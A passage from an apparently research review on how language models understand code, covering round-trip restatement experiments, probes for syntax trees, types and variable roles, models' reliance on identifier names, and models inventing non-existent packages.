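A model can work from long prose if it includes the exact names the model needs. In another experiment, Arman and Molybog had a model look up configuration settings with easily confused names, such as `max_retries` and `max_retry_delay`, in a long description. The model failed all eight attempts when the description explained each setting without giving its exact name, and succeeded in all eight when equally long prose included the names. Documentation written for human readers can also omit details that a model needs. Arman and Molybog took pages about three files from OpenWiki,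 a tool that documents code. Files rebuilt from those pages passed 0, 67 and 0 per cent of the tests, compared with 73, 100 and 85 per cent for files rebuilt from Arman and Molybog's own descriptions. For two of the files, OpenWiki had left out an internal detail that the tests or the code needed.

Summaries lose even more when the code is long. Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, had GPT-4o-mini describe 40 faulty methods from real Python projects and rebuild each one ten times. When it described only the general purpose, one of the 400 rebuilt methods gave the same test results as the original. When it described the implementation in detail, eight did. Code rebuilt from the general descriptions also shared fewer n-grams with the original. These rates are much lower than one-line snippets would give, because many of the methods depended on code elsewhere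 in the project, and about three in ten rebuilt versions crashed. Still, they make it quite plausible that p(f) is low for ordinary comments.

### Other criteria favour other forms

Structured forms often don't help language models, though one might expect them to if GPT-4o's choices reflected how models in general comprehend code. In *NL in the Middle*, Tai, Nie and colleagues (2025) had Open GPT4 8X7B, an open model much weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, translate programs between five languages by way of an intermediate text, and ran the results. When the model had only that text to work from, 10.7 per cent of translations succeeded with an English summary and 2.6 per cent with a syntax tree, both far below the 28.6 per cent for direct translation. When the model could see the code and wrote the intermediate text as part of its reasoning, 42.4 per cent succeeded with the summary and 32.2 per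 cent with the tree. English also did best in *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (2026), which compared it with pseudocode, graphs and a compiler-style representation for transforming code.

The best level of detail varies with the task. *DuET* (2026) used pseudocode to help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predict test outputs, and moderately abstract pseudocode worked better than very concrete pseudocode. For debugging, *NL-Debugging* (2025) found that a detailed sketch in English worked better overall than pseudocode or a list of key points, though key points may suit weaker models.

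How well pseudocode preserves a program also depends on which model writes it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?*, turned solutions to programming problems into pseudocode and back into the original language, then ran the tests. With ten attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rebuilt a working program from its own pseudocode for 95 per cent of the easy problems and 74 per cent of the hard ones. The 7-billion-parameter version rebuilt only 39 per cent of the hard ones from its own pseudocode, but 56 per cent from pseudocode by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. So a filter that kept only pseudocode that could be turned back into a working program would keep more from some models than from others, even if all of them chose pseudocode equally often.

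### Comments, pseudocode and flowcharts on request

Li and colleagues also ran the loop on the same 500 snippets with a prescribed form: a comment, pseudocode or a flowchart. They replaced the non-code score with GPT-4o's rating of how fluent and concise the comment was, how well-formed the pseudocode was, or how clear the flowchart was. The comment for `warnings.simplefilter('always')` was "Set the warnings filter to always display warnings", which is a good comment. The requested flowcharts also look more like flowcharts. One, for a line that finds duplicates in a list, has a start, an end and a yes/no branch.

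For all three forms, the final restatements scored higher than those from the first trial, and Li and colleagues credit the feedback. But the loop returns the trial with the highest sum of scores, including the first, so the sum cannot go down. It would usually go up even if the feedback were useless. If every trial received a random score between 0 and 1, the first would average 0.5 and the best of four would average 0.8. A fair comparison would use the best of the same number of independent trials by the writer without feedback. Real improvement is still likely in some cases, since Maveli and colleagues saw gains from a first round of revision in their compression tasks.

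This experiment could have settled much of the question about comments. Every snippet received a comment, so the proportion of comments scoring above 0.9 for similarity would directly estimate how many pass that part of the filter. Li and colleagues published the scores only as a plot and don't give this proportion. If it was close to zero, comments could hardly have appeared in the open experiment, whatever GPT-4o preferred. If most comments passed, their rarity in the open experiment would be much better evidence that GPT-4o preferred other forms.

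### Separating preference from scoring

Nobody appears to have replicated the open experiment or otherwise studied which forms models freely choose for restating code. The distribution therefore describes one model from 2024 on very short snippets, and it may not hold for other models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested how well models follow instructions in prompts of different formats, and found that the best format for one model could be the worst for another. The models were reading these formats, not writing in them, but the result gives little reason to expect a common preference.

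An experiment to separate the two explanations would give several current models the same code, including whole functions, under three conditions. Researchers would keep every restatement and sort them all before calculating any scores, without knowing which condition each came from. The explanations predict different results:

| Condition | If the model prefers structured forms | If the scoring produces them |
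|---|---|---|
| "Restate this code", with no purpose given | mostly structured | mostly comments |
| The same, with a warning that someone must rebuild the code | mostly structured | more structured forms than before |
| The warning, plus scores, feedback and the filter | mostly structured | mostly structured |

The first condition would need several neutral wordings, since a single one could suggest a form. A second part would assign each form to every snippet and score the results by n-grams and by running the code. This would give p(f) for each form, and with it the distribution that the filter would produce from a writer with no preference.

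Asking a model which form it prefers would be a poor substitute for observing what it writes. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) compared what eight models recommended for a project with what they then used in their code, and found that the recommendations predicted the choices poorly. It suggests that such habits may come from what is common in the training data or from later fine-tuning. A stable preference for dictionaries could have the same origin, since web services constantly exchange data in that format. The model might write dictionaries for that reason alone, and Li and colleagues did not examine its hidden states for a similar structure.

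## Syntax: written trees and tables against internal structure

To show that GPT-4o grasps grammar, Li and colleagues point above all to an XML restatement. XML is a text format in which pairs of named tags enclose content or further pairs of tags, so it can express a tree. The original line uses Django, a Python framework for web applications:

```
MyModel.objects.update(timestamp=F('timestamp') + timedelta(days=36524.25))
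```

`F('timestamp')` stands for the value that each row of a database table already has in its `timestamp` column. The line therefore moves every timestamp forward by 36,524.25 days, which is a hundred years. Li and colleagues call GPT-4o's XML a plausible syntax tree, but they don't set it beside a parser's tree. For the part that computes the new value, the two look like this:

```
Python's parser                     GPT-4o's XML

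addition                            call to F
├─ call to F                        ├─ timestamp
│   └─ 'timestamp'                  ├─ +
└─ call to timedelta                └─ call to timedelta
    └─ days = 36524.25                  └─ days = 36524.25
```

In the parser's tree, the addition is the parent of both calls. In the XML, the tag for the call to `F` also encloses the plus sign and the call to `timedelta`. Read literally, the XML describes `F('timestamp' + timedelta(days=36524.25))`, which raises an error because Python cannot add a `timedelta` to a string.

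A restatement can differ from a parser's tree without being wrong. The XML describes the code more coarsely than Python's parser does when it treats `objects.update` as one method name instead of two nested lookups. Parsers differ from each other in the same way. *Abstract Syntax Tree for Programming Language Understanding and Representation* (2023) compared four common ones and found large differences in the size, depth and level of abstraction of their trees. Moving the plus sign into the call, however, is a mistake because it changes what the program does.

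### Why the round trip succeeds anyway

The round-trip score can't reveal this mistake, because it compares the two programs and ignores the XML between them. But the reader almost certainly corrected the mistake by putting the addition outside the call, since Li and colleagues kept only restatements that passed a cutoff of 0.9. Code that followed the XML literally would have the same 20 tokens as the original with one bracket moved, for a text score of 0.88. To pass, it would also need a syntax score of about 0.92, but every subtree containing the moved addition would fail to match.

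Recovering the code from the XML was not difficult. The XML lists the names, the operator and the number in their original order, so a reader could ignore the nesting and fill in the brackets. Adding a `timedelta` to an `F` expression is also a common Django idiom, and the reader presumably used its knowledge of that idiom to restore the quotation marks around `'timestamp'`, which the XML omits.

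Tables and dictionaries leave more of the structure to the reader. Another of the snippets finds an element on a web page and reads its link address:

```
driver.find_element_by_css_selector('someclass').get_attribute('href')
```

GPT-4o wrote a one-row table with `driver` under "DriverContext", "Find" under "Action", `'someclass'` under "Selector" and `href` under "Attribute". The table doesn't show that the second call works on the result of the first, and it omits "css". The reader must have supplied the exact name of the first method, because with any other name it would have scored at most 0.87. The dictionary for a line containing `int(1000 * random.random())` lists the conversion to an integer beside the multiplication, whereas the parser's tree has the multiplication inside the conversion. The order matters because `1000 * int(random.random())` is always 0. Li and colleagues are right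 that these restatements divide code into sensible components, but the restatements don't reliably record how the components fit together, which a syntax tree is meant to show.

### Syntax trees on request

Current models do much better when explicitly asked for a syntax tree. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2023) requested trees for 75 short programs in four languages and checked them against a parser's. The latest version of their paper, *Exploring Code Analysis*, covers 21 models, up to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' trees had three or four levels where the parser's had seven or eight. To avoid penalising this, the researchers simplified the trees before comparing them automatically, and two specialists also judged the trees by hand. A tree that only left out minor details counted as incomplete, but a tree failed if it had invented nodes or a node where the grammar forbids it. The best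 models scored above 90 per cent.

The automatic comparison checked for missing kinds of statement, missing keywords, and loops or branches in the wrong place. It would apparently miss a plus sign inside the wrong call, so the specialists had to catch that kind of error. Still, the result makes it unlikely that GPT-4o's misplaced plus sign reflects a general limit of language models. Nobody had specified the format GPT-4o was writing in, and its score rewarded text that didn't look like code.

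Ma and colleagues infer that a model which writes a correct syntax tree can work out the underlying grammar. This is a reasonable claim about ability, but the model may work out the structure only because it was asked for a tree. The written tree doesn't show whether the model builds anything similar when it completes or repairs code.

### How a probe recovers a tree

Researchers first looked for whole trees in hidden states with English sentences. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, found a transformation of the hidden states of two early language models that revealed the sentences' grammatical trees, and found none in simpler baselines. *AST-Probe* (2022) applied the idea to code. A probe outputs numbers and labels, so the tree has to be turned into lists of these first. Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *CoHalLo*, describe the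 conversion, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Make the tree binary. A node with more than two children gets extra nodes without a label, written ∅, and a node with a single child merges with that child.
2. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, find the lowest node that contains both. A list d records how high this node is in the tree, and a list c records its label.
3. In a third list, u, record the labels of merged nodes, so that the conversion can be reversed.

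Jia and colleagues count levels down from the root for d, while *AST-Probe* uses the height above the tokens. The example below uses heights. It reduces the Django expression to five tokens, leaving out the brackets and `days=`:

| Neighbouring tokens | Parser's tree: d and c | GPT-4o's XML: d and c |
|---|---|---|
| `F`, `'timestamp'` | 1, call | 4, call |
| `'timestamp'`, `+` | 3, addition | 3, ∅ |
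| `+`, `timedelta` | 2, ∅ | 2, ∅ |
| `timedelta`, `36524.25` | 1, call | 1, call |

A program rebuilds a tree from d by cutting the row of tokens at the largest number, then cutting each piece at its own largest number, and so on. For the parser's tree, the first cut comes after `'timestamp'` and separates the two sides of the addition, while for the XML it comes after `F`.

The probe projects the hidden states into a space with far fewer dimensions and predicts the lists from the projected vectors of neighbouring tokens. Training adjusts the projection so that the predictions match the parser's lists as closely as possible. *AST-Probe* found that 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions were enough, and that the middle layers worked best. Its models were small and read code in both directions, so the hidden state at `F` could already reflect the plus sign further on, which is impossible in a current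 model that reads from left to right.

A recovered tree is scored by counting the nodes that have the right label and cover the right tokens, and a written tree can be scored the same way. In the shortened example, the parser's tree has three labelled nodes and the XML has two, and only the call to `timedelta` matches. Precision is therefore 1/2 and recall is 1/3, so the F1 score, their harmonic mean, is 0.4. The same XML scored more than 0.9 on the round trip.

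Jia and colleagues used the probe to find faulty lines in generated code. They trained a model to recognise code that doesn't do what was asked, recovered trees from its hidden states, and ranked lines by how far these trees differed from the parser's. The top-ranked line was faulty in 43 per cent of cases, and at least one of the top ten was faulty in 83 per cent. They interpret the differences as clues to the syntax that the model treated as important. But a node may be missing from a recovered tree because the model discarded something irrelevant to its task, or because the probe failed to extract it.

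In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026) grouped hidden states into clusters by a property such as the distance between two tokens in the syntax tree, then assigned new states to the nearest cluster instead of training a classifier. They compared a transformer, the usual kind of language model, with a state space model, an alternative that needs less computation for long inputs. Both models had the same size and training data. When they were trained further to infer types, the state space model lost information about the tree, especially about tokens close together, while the transformer gained some. The transformer was also better at inferring types. This suggests that information about the tree helps with the task, though two models can differ in many other ways.

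### Syntax from layer to layer

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* trained a linear probe on each layer to predict which type of tree node a token belongs to, such as a function definition or a loop. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and lowest in the middle layers, where *AST-Probe* recovered trees best. The minimum was around layer 9 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 36 of 64 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, after which accuracy rose again.

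These results probably don't conflict, because the probes tested for different properties. A token's node type can often be predicted from the token alone, since `for` almost always belongs to a loop, for example, and the first layers still carry the token's identity largely unchanged. How tokens group into larger expressions depends on other tokens, so the model needs several layers to compute it. The models also differ in size and in the direction in which they process text.

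In another measurement, the researchers replaced the variable names in each program with random strings and compared the hidden states, averaged over all tokens, before and after. They also compared programs that solve the same problem in different languages. Similarity was highest, or close to it, in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and 31 to 43 of Qwen, so the researchers locate a program's logic in the middle layers. But an average over all tokens is too crude to show much about syntax, because moving one bracket would hardly change it, even when the move changes the program's result.

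The researchers also identified neurons, individual units inside a layer, that were especially active and influential for one programming language, and set their output to zero. Disabling 315 Go neurons cut the share of Go exercises that Llama solved from 34.8 to 4.3 per cent, while its share for Python fell only from 46.3 to 44.5. Disabling 315 random neurons left Go at 32.9. The model therefore needs these neurons to write Go, but it is unknown whether they carry Go's grammar, its library names or something else. The effect also wasn't always limited to one language. Disabling the Python neurons in the same model cut its success in JavaScript from 40.9 to 9.2 per cent.

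### Types without the function that fits them

Types go beyond grammar because they determine which combinations of expressions make sense. Gorgone and Carcassi's probes recovered an argument's type from hidden states almost perfectly when names weren't misleading. In one of their programs, `f_a` adds 1 to its argument and `f_b` returns its argument's length. The code then calls one of them on `n`, which is 30328. Only `f_a` fits, because a number has no length.

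Researchers built the same programs in Java, in Python with type annotations and in Python without them, with different random names in each. They then tested some probes on a language absent from the probes' training data. On a scale where chance is 0 and the maximum is 87.5, a probe trained on unannotated Python scored 73 on Java for SantaCoder, the smaller of the two models, and 47 for CodeLlama-7B. The representation of types therefore seems to be partly shared between languages, and it doesn't merely repeat annotations.

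For Python without annotations, though, the probes had trouble with everything that follows from the argument's type:

| Property to recover | Maximum | CodeLlama-7B | SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of the argument | 87.5 | 84 | 85 |
| Type of the function's result | 87.5 | 44 | 40 |
| Which of the two functions fits | 50 | 12 | 4 |

A score of 4 in the last row means that the probe chose the right function about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, even though the model was about to write the function's name at this position. The model evidently had the argument's type, but a linear probe found little sign that it had used the type to choose. The model might represent the choice in a form that a linear probe can't detect. With annotations, the scores in the last row rose to 47 and 43.

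### The roles of variables

Vasson and colleagues (October 2026) ran the most thorough test so far of whether a probe has found the property it is named after. They used eleven variable roles that Jorma Sajaniemi, a researcher in the psychology of programming, had defined long before to describe how people understand programs. A *gatherer* accumulates values, a *stepper* goes through a predictable sequence, and a *most-wanted holder* keeps the best value so far. A variable's role depends on how its value changes from one update to the next, so `x += 1` in a loop makes `x` a stepper, while `x += price` makes it a gatherer.

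The researchers wrote rules that assign roles to variables by analysing a program's structure, control flow and data flow, and applied them to 126,926 files in five languages. A person also labelled a sample of 660 variables. The person agreed with 85.5 per cent of the roles the rules assigned, and the rules found 67.8 per cent of the roles the person assigned. These percentages don't apply to all the files, because the sample was deliberately rich in rare roles and difficult cases. The probes learned from the rules' labels, so their scores measure agreement with the rules.

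For the main test, the researchers paired each variable that had a role with a similar variable that lacked it. They report the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random variable with the role higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over roles and layers, the AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.913 for the five models. On a smaller set of pairs, replacing the variables' names with neutral ones lowered the AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.017, to between 0.878 and 0.887. A classifier that only counted character sequences in the code reached 0.72 on these renamed pairs. So the hidden states contain a good deal more information about roles than names and familiar snippets of text provide.

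The researchers then edited programs so that the variable lost its role, for example by changing `total += x` to `total = x`, which keeps only the latest value. The probe scored the original above the edited version in 81 to 88 per cent of cases, but it still classified 68 to 71 per cent of the edited versions as having the role. The threshold for classifying a variable as having the role came from pairs in which the variable without the role was usually in unrelated code. An edited program still has the loop, the starting value of zero and the name `total`, so its score falls but often stays above the threshold. The score apparently depends more on surroundings in which the role is common than on the update that defines the role. Language models reviewed the edits and nobody ran the edited programs, so some labels may be wrong, but hardly enough to explain a rate of about 70 per cent.

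The result also depends on where the probe reads. In `total += x`, the name comes before the part that determines its role, so the hidden state at the name cannot reflect that part. The researchers therefore inserted a second mention of the variable after the statement, such as `print(total)`, and read the hidden state there. A separate comparison at one layer shows the difference:

| Position of the probe | Original scored above edited version (%) |
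|---|---|
| At the variable's name in the statement | 49.5–59.4 |
| At the end of the statement | 79.0–91.5 |
| At the inserted mention | 85.6–92.0 |

The probe's accuracy was close to chance at the name itself. It did nearly as well at the end of the statement as at the inserted mention, so most of the information was available without adding anything to the program.

Vasson and colleagues also gave twelve models a role's definition, the code and a variable's name, and asked whether the variable had that role. The best, Gemma 3 27B, answered correctly in 72 per cent of cases after seeing eight worked examples, where guessing gives 50. Its average precision, a ranking measure for which guessing also gives 50, was 77 per cent, against an average of 90 for the probes. The comparison is loose, because the two tests used different pairs and mostly different models, none of them trained to follow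 instructions. Still, it suggests that a model's hidden states can contain more about a variable than the model writes. When asked to describe how a variable called `exit_code` changes, Gemma 3 27B gave it an initial value of `None` that wasn't in the code.

Whether models use the role information when they write programs remains open. Removing directions associated with the roles mostly broke the programs, and adding them did little better. In one case, adding a most-wanted-holder direction turned a function that only returned 0 into a working search for the most frequent item. In another, adding a direction for a different role changed a correct substring test into an equality test, which failed two of the three checks. Over all three models, programs that gained the intended role and passed their tests were at most 1.9 points more common than with random directions, a difference that could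 be chance. In a separate comparison, the researchers tried adding the directions at several strengths, including zero, on a set of trial tasks. Among the strengths that did not reduce the number of correct programs, they chose the one that most often produced the intended role in a program that passed its tests. In ten of eleven combinations of model and role, none of these strengths did better than adding nothing.

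This doesn't prove that the models ignore roles. The models were small, and the weakest solved only 14 of the 121 tasks before any intervention. A direction that works well for recognising a role may also work poorly for producing one, since writing a gatherer requires a loop, a starting value and an update that fit together. However, the probes' high scores don't show that the models use the roles.

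### Comparing a written tree with a probed one

Comparing a written tree with a probed one requires both from the same model for the same code. Li and colleagues and Ma and colleagues collected written trees without examining hidden states, while *AST-Probe* and Jia and colleagues recovered trees from hidden states without having the models write any. GPT-4o's hidden states aren't public, so researchers would have to repeat the XML example with an open model.

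If both trees matched the parser's, their agreement would be weak evidence that the two are connected, since any two accurate descriptions of the same line agree. A shared mistake would be much stronger evidence. If a model wrote the plus sign inside the call to `F`, and a probe that usually got such expressions right put it there too, the written error would probably come from how the model had read the line.

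If the written tree were wrong and the probed one right, the model might have had the structure and lost it in writing. This is easy to do in XML, because the tag for the addition has to open before anything about `F` is written, although `F` comes first in the line. However, the probe might have learned to parse the tokens itself, so researchers would need a control like the one Jin and Rinard used when they gave the robot's commands new meanings. If the written tree were right and the probe failed, the structure might be in another layer or in a form the probe can't detect. The model might also work out the structure only while writing, since every new token takes another pass through all the layers.

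The best test would use expressions that contain the same tokens but group them differently. `abs(x + y)` and `abs(x) + y` differ only in the position of one bracket, and for x = −3 and y = 1 their values are 2 and 4. A researcher could find hidden states from which a probe recovers the grouping, and copy them from one expression into the other. If the tree the model writes and the value it gives both switched to the other grouping, the copied states would contain structure that the model uses for both. If only the tree switched, the model would be getting the value some other way, and even a perfect tree would not show how.

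## Library calls and comments: meaning taken from names

A syntax tree can show that `os.getpid()` is an argument of `os.kill`, but not what either function does. The snippet doesn't include the code of these functions, so a model has to infer their meaning from their names or have learned it from documentation, examples or the library's source code. The name `getpid`, for example, looks like an abbreviation of "get process ID". Both sources usually lead to the same description, so it is hard to tell which one a model used.

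### Two calls that GPT-4o restated

Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can work out an API's purpose from its name, which they compare to guessing a phrase from its abbreviation. In their example, GPT-4o restated `os.getpid` as "Get current process ID". But Python's documentation describes the function in almost the same words, so GPT-4o could have remembered them.

Another of the snippets looks for a pattern in a line of text and prints what it finds:

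```
print (re.search('>.*<', line).group(0))

OUTPUT (TEXT (EXTRACT (PATTERN_MATCH('>.*<', CONTEXT:LINE), PART:0)))
```

`PATTERN_MATCH` is an apt paraphrase of `re.search`. The word "search" doesn't imply a pattern, so GPT-4o must have known that `re` is Python's library for text patterns, or recognised `'>.*<'` as one. But the new name blurs the difference between `re.search` and `re.match`, which matches only at the start of the text. On the line `<b>hi</b>`, `re.search` finds `>hi<`, while `re.match` finds nothing and the program stops with an error. If the reader had written `re.match`, the restatement would still have passed the similarity cutoff, with a score of 0.91.

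The pseudocode for the call to `os.kill` contradicts itself. Leaving out its list of libraries, it reads:

```
os.kill(os.getpid(), signal.SIGUSR1)

Function: terminate_process
1. Get current process ID: ('PID')
2. Send signal ('SIGUSR1') to process ('PID')
```

Despite its name, `os.kill` sends a signal, a short message that the operating system delivers to a running program. SIGUSR1 has no fixed meaning. It ends a program by default, but a program can be written to respond in another way, such as reopening its log file, and keep running. The heading "terminate_process" rephrases the word "kill", whereas the second step describes what the call does. That step still doesn't prove that GPT-4o knew the behaviour, since the word "signal" also appears in the code.

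Functions with misleading names make a better test. In Python, `'report.txt'.rstrip('.txt')` returns `repor`, because `rstrip` removes every dot, t and x from the end of the text, not just the ending `.txt` as a reader might expect from the name. A model that describes this call correctly must have learned the behaviour from something other than the name.

Most researchers have instead renamed functions and variables whose code the model can see. The model could work out the answer from that code without the names, so any change in its answer shows how much it relied on them. Relying on the name is much easier to excuse for a library call, because the model usually can't see the code behind it.

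### Removing the names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, had four models summarise Python code before and after renaming. Some of the code came from ClassEval, a set of classes for everyday applications with descriptive names. (A class bundles data with the functions that work on it.) The rest came from LiveCodeBench and consisted of solutions to competitive programming problems, where half the variable names have about two characters or fewer. GPT-4o compared each summary with a reference, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale of 0 to 100:

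| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, renamed | Algorithms, original names | Algorithms, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One of the classes implements the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game from the original code, but after the renaming it described the code line by line, as updates to a grid, without saying what they were for. Such a summary can be correct and still get a low rating, because the reference mentions the game. Names can also carry information that the rest of the code lacks. If a class multiplies two numbers and adds up the results, only the names show whether it is calculating prices or weights. The fall from 87.3 to 58.7 therefore reflects both lost information and a failure to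 recognise what the code does. GPT-4o also rated its own summaries, although this should affect both versions in much the same way.

Predicting a program's output should not depend on names, because renaming leaves the output unchanged. Le and colleagues tried four kinds of renaming on complex programs and had the models reason step by step. These are the percentages of correct predictions on 96 LiveCodeBench programs, averaged over five runs:

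| Model | Original | Placeholders such as `var1` | Look-alike strings | Terms from another field | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

The researchers infer that models use names as a shortcut. But misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up, did the least harm to GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, when they should do the most if models relied on what names mean. Names made of long strings of near-identical characters did the most harm to all four models. Much of the loss probably comes from mixing up variables that look alike, which would trouble people too.

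Another of their experiments gives better evidence of a shortcut. They changed the programs' inputs so that the correct outputs also changed, then counted how often a model still answered with the output from the original dataset. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3, and DeepSeek V3 never did it. Familiar names seem to have sometimes led a model to recall an answer from training instead of working out the new one.

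A name can also prompt a model to use a formula. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a model predicting the output of a Java program with a method called `binomialCoefficient`. The model calculated the result from the textbook formula instead of following the loops. The answer was correct, but the formula would have given the same answer if the program had contained a bug.

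*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models that answered without written reasoning. Replacing names with generic ones lowered their accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points on programs that originally had meaningful function names, and by only 2.4 points on programs whose functions already had names like `f`. The two groups of programs differ in other ways too, but the gap is what we would expect if the models had been using the meaning of the names.

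### Names borrowed from another program

When accuracy falls after renaming, the model may have followed the wrong names, or it may only have lacked the right ones. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) designed an evaluation called Face/Off to distinguish the two. They put names from an unrelated donor program into the program under test to check whether answers moved towards the donor. They tested old models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and several much smaller ones.

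In the clearest experiment, a model saw a piece of code and had to choose between its description and the donor's. Guessing would give 50 per cent:

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

With placeholders, three of the four models did about as well as before, so they could recognise the right description from the code alone. When given the donor's names, the same three followed them and chose the wrong description in 21 to 27 per cent of cases.

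Summaries also moved towards the donor's description, resembling it more than a random one but less than the correct one. The measures count shared words, so a summary could score as similar to the donor's description just by repeating a borrowed function name. On such measures, a summary gains more from getting the topic right than from getting the behaviour right. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of each program into nonsense, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries scored 15.0 for word overlap, the same as its summaries of intact programs with placeholders for names. Its summaries of intact programs with the original names scored 18.8.

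In one case GPT-3.5-turbo had to finish a function that originally computed the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the numbers from their mean. With names from a donor, the beginning looked like this:

```
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The model then counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference, ignoring the mean that the existing line had computed. This mistake is less clear than it appears, because the function's name was the best available clue to its purpose. Shen and colleagues report that the model received no description of the task, and many different functions start by computing a mean. With placeholders, the model wrote the correct function and called one of its own variables `mad`. It had probably recognised the exercise, which comes from the public benchmark HumanEval.

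### Moving the name of a library function

Renaming a library function in the usual way would break the program, because Python would no longer find the function. Shen and colleagues solved this by giving the function a second name first. Applied to the earlier example, their method would give:

```
f0 = re.search
print(f0('>.*<', line).group(0))
```

The program still calls `re.search`, but the call itself now uses the name `f0`, so a model has to connect `f0` with the line above. The extra line might itself confuse a model, so the researchers also tested programs with similar extra code that did nothing. Adding such code to programs that kept their original names lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at matching code with descriptions from 78 to 64 per cent.

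Moving the library names away from the calls lowered matching accuracy by another 2 to 4 points in all four models, compared with programs that already had useless extra code and placeholders for local names. Summaries also got slightly worse. The models thus benefit from seeing a library function's name where it is called. The effect is small, but the name was still in the program, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would do without it.

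### A task in which names hardly matter

Shen and colleagues also selected 317 variables whose type follows from nearby code, for example because the program assigns a list to the variable. For each one, they renamed only that variable, using either a placeholder or a real name that suggests a different type. With the original names, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B identified the correct type in 83 to 91 per cent of cases. Renaming changed these rates by about three percentage points at most, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with misleading names than with the originals.

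Gorgone and Carcassi's probes, by contrast, lost up to 23 points when variables had misleading names. The models and programs were different, but a misleading name may well make a type harder to read from hidden states without changing the model's answer. Neutral names hardly affected even Vasson and colleagues' probes for the roles of variables. Models seem to depend most on names when they would otherwise have to combine many lines of code to work out an overall purpose, and least when a single line gives the answer.

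### Familiar names with new definitions

A program can also give a familiar name a new meaning. The Python statement `len, print = print, len` swaps two standard functions, so `len` now prints a value and `print` returns its length. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) placed such swaps before 1,000 real functions and compared the probabilities that models assigned to a correct and an incorrect continuation. Every model assigned a higher probability to the incorrect one, which ignored the swap. In a multiple-choice version, GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4 per cent of the time, and two early Claude models did so 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

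Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have had similar trouble. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 leading models the complete rules of a small language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. Under the usual rules, the best accuracy was about 90 per cent. Other versions made `+` subtract and `<` mean "greater than". Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points as the rules became less conventional and the programs more complex. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) also found that three leading models often gave redefined logical operators their usual meanings, though its test had only 30 tasks.

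A model that ignores the swap may be relying on the word `len` or on its memory of what `len` normally does. These experiments can't distinguish the two, because both lead to the same mistake, but they do show that at least one can override a definition in the prompt. This matters for restatements of ordinary code, since programs often define their own version of a function with a familiar name.

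### Functions and packages that do not exist

An invented function has no behaviour, so a model that describes one can only be extrapolating from its name. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible requests, many for packages that don't exist. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers, and its judgments mostly agreed with human labels on a sample of 138.

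One request was for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, an invented JavaScript package for loading settings from a file. Sixteen of the 17 models treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest at 671 billion parameters, explained how to install it, described its options and gave a security tip. The options it listed, such as `path` and `encoding`, are those of `dotenv`, a real package. The model could describe how a real library behaves, but the name had led it to the wrong one. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest overall rate of such errors, attributed another invented package to Microsoft.

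The models detected misspelled names of real packages 86 per cent of the time. When the name was fictional but correctly spelled, they made up code for it 94 per cent of the time. On mathematically impossible requests, the error rate fell from 84 per cent for the smallest model to 32 per cent for larger ones. For plausible packages and functions that don't exist, it fell only from 88 to 61 per cent. This makes sense, because reasoning can show that an algorithm is impossible but not whether somebody has published a package. A model that can look names up in the public registry would avoid this problem. Without a lookup, it could at least flag the package as unfamiliar. Attackers can exploit these errors by publishing malicious packages under names that models tend to invent.

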